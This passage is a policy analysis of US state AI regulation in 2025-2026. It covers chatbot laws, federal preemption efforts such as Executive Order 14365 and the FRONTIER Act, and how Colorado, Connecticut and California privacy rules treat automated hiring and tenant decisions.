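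The weekly posts from Stauss's firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, show the same contrast. Its post for April 20, 2026 reported that chatbot bills had moved in six states the week before, while bills on high-risk systems had not moved in any. One week is little evidence, because several legislatures had already adjourned. But in his survey on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast, Stauss also named pricing, consumer-facing chatbots, health care and provenance (disclosure of the data used to train AI) as major themes, and the only broad law he listed was Colorado's.

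Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted enacted laws for New York University's Center on Technology Policy:

| | By July 1, 2025 | All of 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 159 | 109 |
| States enacting them | 39 | 46 | 29 |
| Data center laws (counted separately) | 27 | 37 | 28 |

The 2026 figures stop before the end of California's session, so the year's total is almost certainly higher. According to these figures, states were still regulating AI, but at a slightly slower pace than the year before, which qualifies the claim in Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) that they were "increasingly" doing so.

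The largest change was in chatbot legislation. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. By July 2026, fourteen more states had passed companion chatbot or similar laws, eight of them under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Brennen found that most of these laws build on the two earlier ones, requiring operators to warn users that they are not talking to a human and to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Bills with Republican support more often included strong age verification and parental oversight.

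Many of the laws exempt customer service tools, internal business software and smart speakers that do not remember earlier conversations, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Engine, which lobbies for startups, singled out Georgia's law in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* for covering chatbots inside other platforms with no exemption. Engine also described a Tennessee law, SB 1700, that only commissions a study of chatbot regulation. In April the Troutman post had correctly listed the bill among advancing chatbot bills, but the listing would have told readers little about what companies in Tennessee would have to do.

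Other laws were narrow in a similar way:

- **Health care:** Maine allowed only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including through AI. At least six laws, in states as different as Iowa and Washington, restricted health insurers' use of AI.
- **Pricing:** Maryland barred food retailers and delivery services from using shoppers' personal data to vary prices. New York had already required a disclosure when an algorithm sets a personalized price, and a retail trade group challenged that law on free speech grounds.
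- **Frontier models:** Illinois legislators passed a safety bill that added yearly outside audits to the approach California and New York had taken in 2025.

Brennen concluded that 2026 had seen the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. That fairly describes what passed, but Colorado's was the only law of its type, and even in 2025 most successful bills were modest. Gluck and colleagues found that only 20 of the 210 bills they tracked that year passed, and the Future of Privacy Forum, which published their review, noted that most of those 20 dealt with government use of AI or state investment.

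Lawmakers also kept proposing broad bills. New York's A 768, filed in 2025 and carried over into 2026, would impose a Colorado-style duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers. It would apply much of what Colorado was about to repeal to a state with more than three times the population. In Washington, a bill on high-risk systems was among the first six AI bills to leave committee in January, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found twelve bills in at least eight states that would let people appeal automated decisions. There is still demand for broad rules, but not enough votes to pass them. In June, Marmor and colleagues named only California, Colorado and Connecticut as having frameworks that covered AI in employment decisions.

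Narrow laws can be as strong as broad ones. Connecticut's SB 5 forbids offering minors an AI companion that could foreseeably encourage harmful behavior or engage in romantic or sexual interactions, and it lets users or their parents sue. A company that makes companion chatbots may well face more legal risk from SB 5 than it would have from either version of SB 2. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists a similar California bill, AB 1064, as vetoed.

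### The moratorium and the executive order

Companies that disliked state rules also had allies in the federal government. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by barring states in a statute from enforcing certain laws. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, for example when a business could not obey both.

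In May 2025 the House of Representatives tried express preemption through a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, with some exceptions. States could still have applied their general consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws to AI, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal Temporary Pause of State AI Laws Clears Procedural Hurdle as Sides* (2025) explained shortly before Stauss joined the firm. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025) reported.

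President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

The order criticized Colorado's 2024 Act without giving its name. Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* summarized the order's argument that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might push AI systems to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. The order also called for a proposal for federal legislation that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to what the White House would ask Congress to preempt and don't stop the task force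 from suing over such laws, although David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would not target child safety laws.

The order's effect is hard to judge. In its January review, Stauss's firm saw no effect on the number of bills filed, but suggested that lawmakers of both parties might regard chatbots and pricing as safe subjects. In February, Troutman Pepper Locke reported that a Utah bill had drawn the administration's attention, so Republican states could face pressure too.

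Brennen thought federal pressure might explain why fewer states had enacted AI laws, with the count falling from 39 in 2025 to 29 at the same point in 2026. Legislative schedules account for four of the ten, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had all passed AI laws by that point in 2025 but had no regular session in 2026.

The threat to broadband money had no clear effect either. States that had not passed AI laws by July had more of this funding at stake, an average of $921 million compared with $742 million for states that had. But Brennen expected California to act later in the year, and moving it to the other group would reverse the difference. He found more signs of influence in the subjects states chose, since there was a lot of activity on child safety and data centers. Parents' worries and rising electricity bills would probably have led to much of that activity anyway.

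### Federal proposals in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws in general. In March the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as impliedly preempted where it conflicted with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Until a court accepts the theory, such a statement mainly gives companies an argument for lawsuits.

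Congress was moving toward narrower preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft, known as the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier models, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws.

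Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026).

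After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption," under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. The bill as introduced mainly threatened the frontier model laws in California and New York and the similar bill in Illinois. Under Trahan's version, those states could keep any stricter requirements. Connecticut's hiring rules and most of the chatbot laws would probably survive either version, because the hiring rules concern deployers and the chatbot laws largely protect minors.

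Stauss himself has said little about whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. A post on his Troutman Pepper Locke author page reports that 44 attorneys general opposed a federal children's online safety bill in May 2026 because it would preempt their enforcement. The post does not give Stauss's view, and the bill was not mainly about AI.

### One national rule or many state ones

The main argument for a national rule is the cost to companies that operate nationwide of learning, comparing and keeping up with every state's law, which small companies can least afford. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* cited more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025 as context for this concern. But few bills become law, and companies have to comply only with those that do, so that number overstates the problem.

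An employer that uses screening software in California, Colorado and Connecticut will have to notify applicants in all three states. It will have to offer rejected applicants a human review in Colorado, either an opt-out or an appeal in California, and none of these in Connecticut. Only California will require a risk assessment. The employer could follow the strictest rule in all three states, but then one state's legislature would in effect set policy for the other two.

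Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has not offered a substitute. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the 2025 moratorium a ten-year "free pass" in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes another argument by the moratorium's critics, that local officials are often the first to hear about harm from software used in schools, housing or hiring. States can also correct their mistakes, as Colorado did by rewriting its law before it took effect, which would have been much harder with a federal statute.

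States also sometimes align their laws with each other. New York's governor signed the state's frontier model law in 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to match California's almost exactly. But in its January review, Stauss's firm found that lawmakers had no common approach to children's online safety and said this made compliance difficult.

Defenders of state laws had a much better case than supporters of the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The choice is harder when a federal bill imposes real duties. A federal floor, which states can exceed, protects people in states that would otherwise do nothing, but it gives companies little of the uniformity they want because they would still have to follow every stricter state law. A ceiling, which states can't exceed, would give companies that uniformity, but only Congress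 could fix mistakes in the federal standard.

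## Automated decisions under state privacy laws

A privacy law can regulate AI without mentioning it, because software that scores job applicants or tenants has to process their personal data. California's rules on automated decisions, for example, apply to AI that makes important decisions about people. National Law Review's *California Finalizes Groundbreaking Regulations on AI, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that regulators had removed every reference to "artificial intelligence" from the final text.

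Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants, and a recruiter reads the scores before rejecting someone. The employer's duties to that applicant depend on whether the state's privacy law covers job applicants and whether it still applies when a human makes the decision. Most state privacy laws exclude job applicants. California's includes them, but its rules on automated decisions don't apply if the recruiter properly evaluates the scores before deciding.

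### The right to opt out of profiling

By April 2026, more than twenty states had enacted broad consumer data privacy laws, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Compliance Tightrope* (2026). Most of these laws let residents opt out of profiling that contributes to a decision with "legal or similarly significant effects." Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's finances, health or reliability. The decisions covered are mostly those that AI bills call consequential, such as decisions on jobs, housing and loans.

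States differ on what happens when a human takes part in the decision:

| What residents can opt out of | States |
|---|---|
| No profiling | Iowa, Utah |
| Profiling for "solely automated" decisions | Delaware, Maryland, and Connecticut until July 2026 |
| Profiling that is itself "solely automated processing" | Indiana, Tennessee, Texas |
| Profiling for decisions in which humans take part | Minnesota, Connecticut since July 2026, and Colorado in some cases |

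Minnesota's right applies even when a human makes the final decision, while Delaware's does not, according to an article on Mondaq. The Texas wording is harder to interpret. Software can score a prospective tenant without human help, so the processing is arguably "solely automated" even if a landlord then reads the score and decides. But in *CPPA Fines Two Data Brokers*, an article for a privacy software company, Rubash (2026) put Texas and Maryland among the states with the most basic profiling rights.

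These differences rarely matter for job applicants. Colorado's privacy statute exempts employment records, and its definition of a consumer excludes job applicants. Connecticut's law lists employment among the decisions covered by the opt-out but exempts employee data. In Byte Back's *Connecticut Enacts Significant Amendments to State's Data Privacy Law* (2025), Stauss and his colleague Marlaina Pinto called the right to opt out of profiling "an unfulfilled promise." They found the same problem in lending, insurance, education, criminal justice and health care, where the laws exempt most of the organizations or data involved. Housing was one of the few areas where the right had much practical use.

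Under a typical profiling opt-out, the employer in the example has no obligations to the applicant. Some states protect applicants through other laws. Illinois, for example, amended its civil rights statute in 2024 to regulate AI in employment. A post under Stauss's name at Byte Back described the amendment as "not nearly as far-reaching" as Colorado's AI Act.

### Colorado's three levels of human involvement

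Colorado's privacy rules took effect on July 1, 2023. They don't treat a decision as human just because a person approved it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* distinguish three kinds of processing:

- **Solely automated:** no human takes part.
- **Human reviewed:** a human looks at the processing but does too little to count as involved.
- **Human involved:** a human meaningfully considers the data or the software's output, and has the authority to change or influence the outcome.

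These rules don't help job applicants, but they can apply when a landlord's property manager receives a score for each prospective tenant. The manager is only reviewing if they reject everyone below a certain score without opening the files, but is involved if they read the files and sometimes accept a low scorer. Under Rule 9.04, the landlord has to honor an opt-out request unless a human is involved. If one is, the landlord can refuse the request but has to give the tenant information about the profiling and the human's part in it.

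A business that adds a human to an automated decision still has some duties. If the profiling carries certain foreseeable risks, such as unfair treatment, the business must assess them before it starts profiling. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* apply that requirement to all three kinds of processing.

In his slides for an April 2023 talk, *Analyzing the Colorado Privacy Act Final Rules*, Stauss (2023) described the changes from the earlier drafts of the rules as extensive and "mostly pro-business," and listed profiling among the subjects that needed specific attention. He noted that a business must offer a clear way to opt out at or before the time of profiling, and that the universal opt-out signals people can send from a browser cover targeted advertising and data sales but not profiling. A tenant applying for ten apartments may therefore have to make ten separate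 requests, which probably limits how many people use the right to opt out.

### Connecticut's 2025 amendments

Connecticut extended its profiling rights in June 2025 through SB 1295, a bill by Senator James Maroney, whose AI bill had just failed. Stauss and Pinto described the profiling changes as an attempt to regulate AI through the privacy law instead. Some of the text, including the requirement that businesses assess the effects of profiling, came from the failed bill.

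The old law let people opt out of profiling only for "solely" automated decisions. The amendment replaced "solely" with "any," which Stauss and Pinto read as extending the right to decisions that involve humans. They are probably right, since the change would otherwise do very little. But a business could still argue that a decision made by a human is not "automated." Minnesota avoided this problem by not requiring the decision to be automated.

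The amendment also covers decisions made "on behalf of" a business. Stauss and Pinto explained that this includes earlier steps that lead to a final decision. If a screening company removes half the applicants for an apartment before the landlord sees the list, the law can now apply to that first cut. People had asked whether such steps count while Colorado was writing its privacy rules, but the final rules did not resolve the question.

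Where feasible, a person can question the result of a covered decision, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. In housing cases, the person can also correct wrong data and have the decision reconsidered. Minnesota's version is stronger because it allows corrections in every type of case and lets people find out what they could have done to get a different result.

Since August 1, 2026, a month after most of the amendments took effect, businesses have also had to complete an impact assessment for this kind of profiling. The assessment must cover the software's performance, known limitations and monitoring after deployment. According to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute*, no other state's broad privacy law required that much detail.

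The amendments also let businesses use data on traits such as disability to audit their software for bias without the consent they would normally need. A business needs this data to check whether its software treats disabled people worse. It can rely on the audits when defending against discrimination claims, which gives it a reason to investigate, but the amendments don't require it to publish what it finds.

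More businesses now have to comply because the main threshold fell from 100,000 consumers to 35,000 and some financial companies lost an exemption. Stauss and Pinto thought the profiling right might apply to more financial technology firms as a result, depending on how the state regulates them and what data they use. The amendments added no protections for job applicants, who will have to wait for the hiring rules in Connecticut's SB 5, which begin in October 2027.

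In December 2025, Stauss told Bloomberg Law that companies would be dealing with more privacy amendments "for the next decade," as quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Revised Privacy Laws Cast Wider Net for Corporate Compliance* (2025). Connecticut adopted another set of amendments five months later, according to Mintz's *Connecticut Adopts Far-Reaching Amendments To Its Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026).

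### How California narrowed its rules

California's privacy law, the CCPA, covers job applicants as well as customers. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) published its first draft rules on automated decisions in November 2023 and approved the final text in July 2025. In between, it repeatedly narrowed the range of technology the rules would cover.

| Version | Technology covered | Would it cover a score that a careful recruiter uses? |
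|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Anything that makes decisions or helps humans make them | Yes |
| March 2024 | Technology that replaces humans or "substantially" helps them decide | Yes, if the score helps substantially |
| November 2024 | Technology that replaces humans or is a key factor in their decisions | Yes, if the score is a key factor |
| July 2025 | Technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making | No |

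The first draft also covered many uses that were not tied to a particular decision. Byte Back's *CPPA Publishes Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology AI Regulations* (2023) explained that employees could have opted out of keystroke loggers and attention monitors. Shoppers could have opted out of facial recognition and of Bluetooth tracking that predicted their preferences. The agency was also considering opt-outs for behavioral advertising and for using personal data to train automated decisionmaking technology.

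Byte Back expected these rules to make the agency a primary regulator, and perhaps the main one, of business use of AI in the United States. The prediction was reasonable given the draft, but the final rules on automated decisions cover only significant ones, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. The article has no byline, so the prediction can't be credited to Stauss. He has published little on California's rules under his own name, and none of the posts and podcasts on his Regulatory Oversight author page up to June 2026 is mainly about them.

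The CPPA's March 2024 draft still defined automated decision-making technology broadly enough to include simple technology, such as spreadsheet formulas an employer used to decide which employees to fire. By November, the definition was narrower than the original, but it would still have covered a score used as the primary factor in a significant decision, an example given in LexBlog's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November* (2024).

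The agency's board approved the final version on July 24, 2025 by five votes to none, as Faegre Drinker (2025) reported. Technology now "substantially" replaces human decision-making only when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the human must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
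- have the authority to make or change the decision

In the hiring example, a recruiter satisfies this test if they understand the score, read the application and can advance a low scorer. The rules on automated decisions then don't apply, even if the score changed the recruiter's mind. A recruiter who simply rejects everyone below 60 doesn't satisfy the test, so the employer has to comply with the rules.

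A good argument for this test is that it encourages employers to have someone read the applications, which may help applicants more than another notice would. But an applicant can't see how carefully the recruiter worked. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are exercising judgment will not send a notice, so the applicant may never learn that there was a score to challenge. The November 2024 draft would have reduced this problem, but it would also have regulated many decisions that humans actually make.

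### What California employers must do

California's regulations on automated decisionmaking took effect on January 1, 2026, but employers already using covered technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The regulations generally apply only to medium-sized and large for-profit employers, according to Argento, Gordon and Ray in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*.

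The employer has to give applicants a notice before scoring them. According to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, the notice has to explain the purpose of the software, how it works, and how the employer would decide about someone who opted out. It also has to explain the applicant's rights and state that the employer can't retaliate against people who use them.

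The employer then normally has to let applicants opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and consider information the applicant provides.

Section 7221 of the rules makes an exception for hiring. An employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many scoring tools are sold for this use, so the exception could cover a large share of them. The employer must still give notice, and applicants can ask afterwards about the software's logic and how the employer used its output.

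Applicants keep their general CCPA rights to see, correct and delete personal data even when a careful recruiter's involvement takes the employer outside these rules. California's SB 947, signed on September 30, 2026, adds little for applicants because it protects people who are already employed. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

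### The same rejection under four sets of rules

Colorado's two AI laws cover job applicants directly, so the exemptions in its privacy statute don't matter under them.

| Rules | Cover applicants? | Apply if a recruiter decides? | What the employer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical profiling opt-out | No | Depends on the state | Nothing |
| California's final rules | Yes | Only if the recruiter's part falls short of "human involvement" | Notice; an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies; an explanation on request |
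| Colorado's 2024 Act, as written | Yes | Yes, if the score is a substantial factor | Notice; information about the decision; an appeal, with human review if technically feasible |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Yes | Yes, if the score materially influences the decision | Notice; an explanation within thirty days; on request, access to personal data, correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |

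California's rules don't apply to an employer whose recruiter works carefully. Under SB 26-189, that employer may still owe a rejected applicant an explanation and a second review, unless it can rebut the draft rules' presumption that the score influenced the rejection.

Colorado's version is more useful to most rejected applicants because they receive the explanation without asking, when they have a reason to care. Applicants have to opt out earlier, before they know whether the score will help or hurt them. But opting out can prevent a bad automated decision, instead of requiring someone to notice and challenge it.

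Colorado's August draft also set stricter rules than California on who may conduct the human review. Rubash noted that the draft would protect reviewers from retaliation and management pressure, and would treat a complete reversal as evidence that a review was meaningful. California requires a reviewer with real authority but has no comparable protections.

The August draft also created duties for "midstream developers," companies that build someone else's decision technology into their own product. In recruiting software, for example, one company often sells the platform and another supplies the scoring model. The platform company would have to obtain the model's documentation and make it available to the employer, who would otherwise have trouble explaining to a rejected applicant what the score meant.
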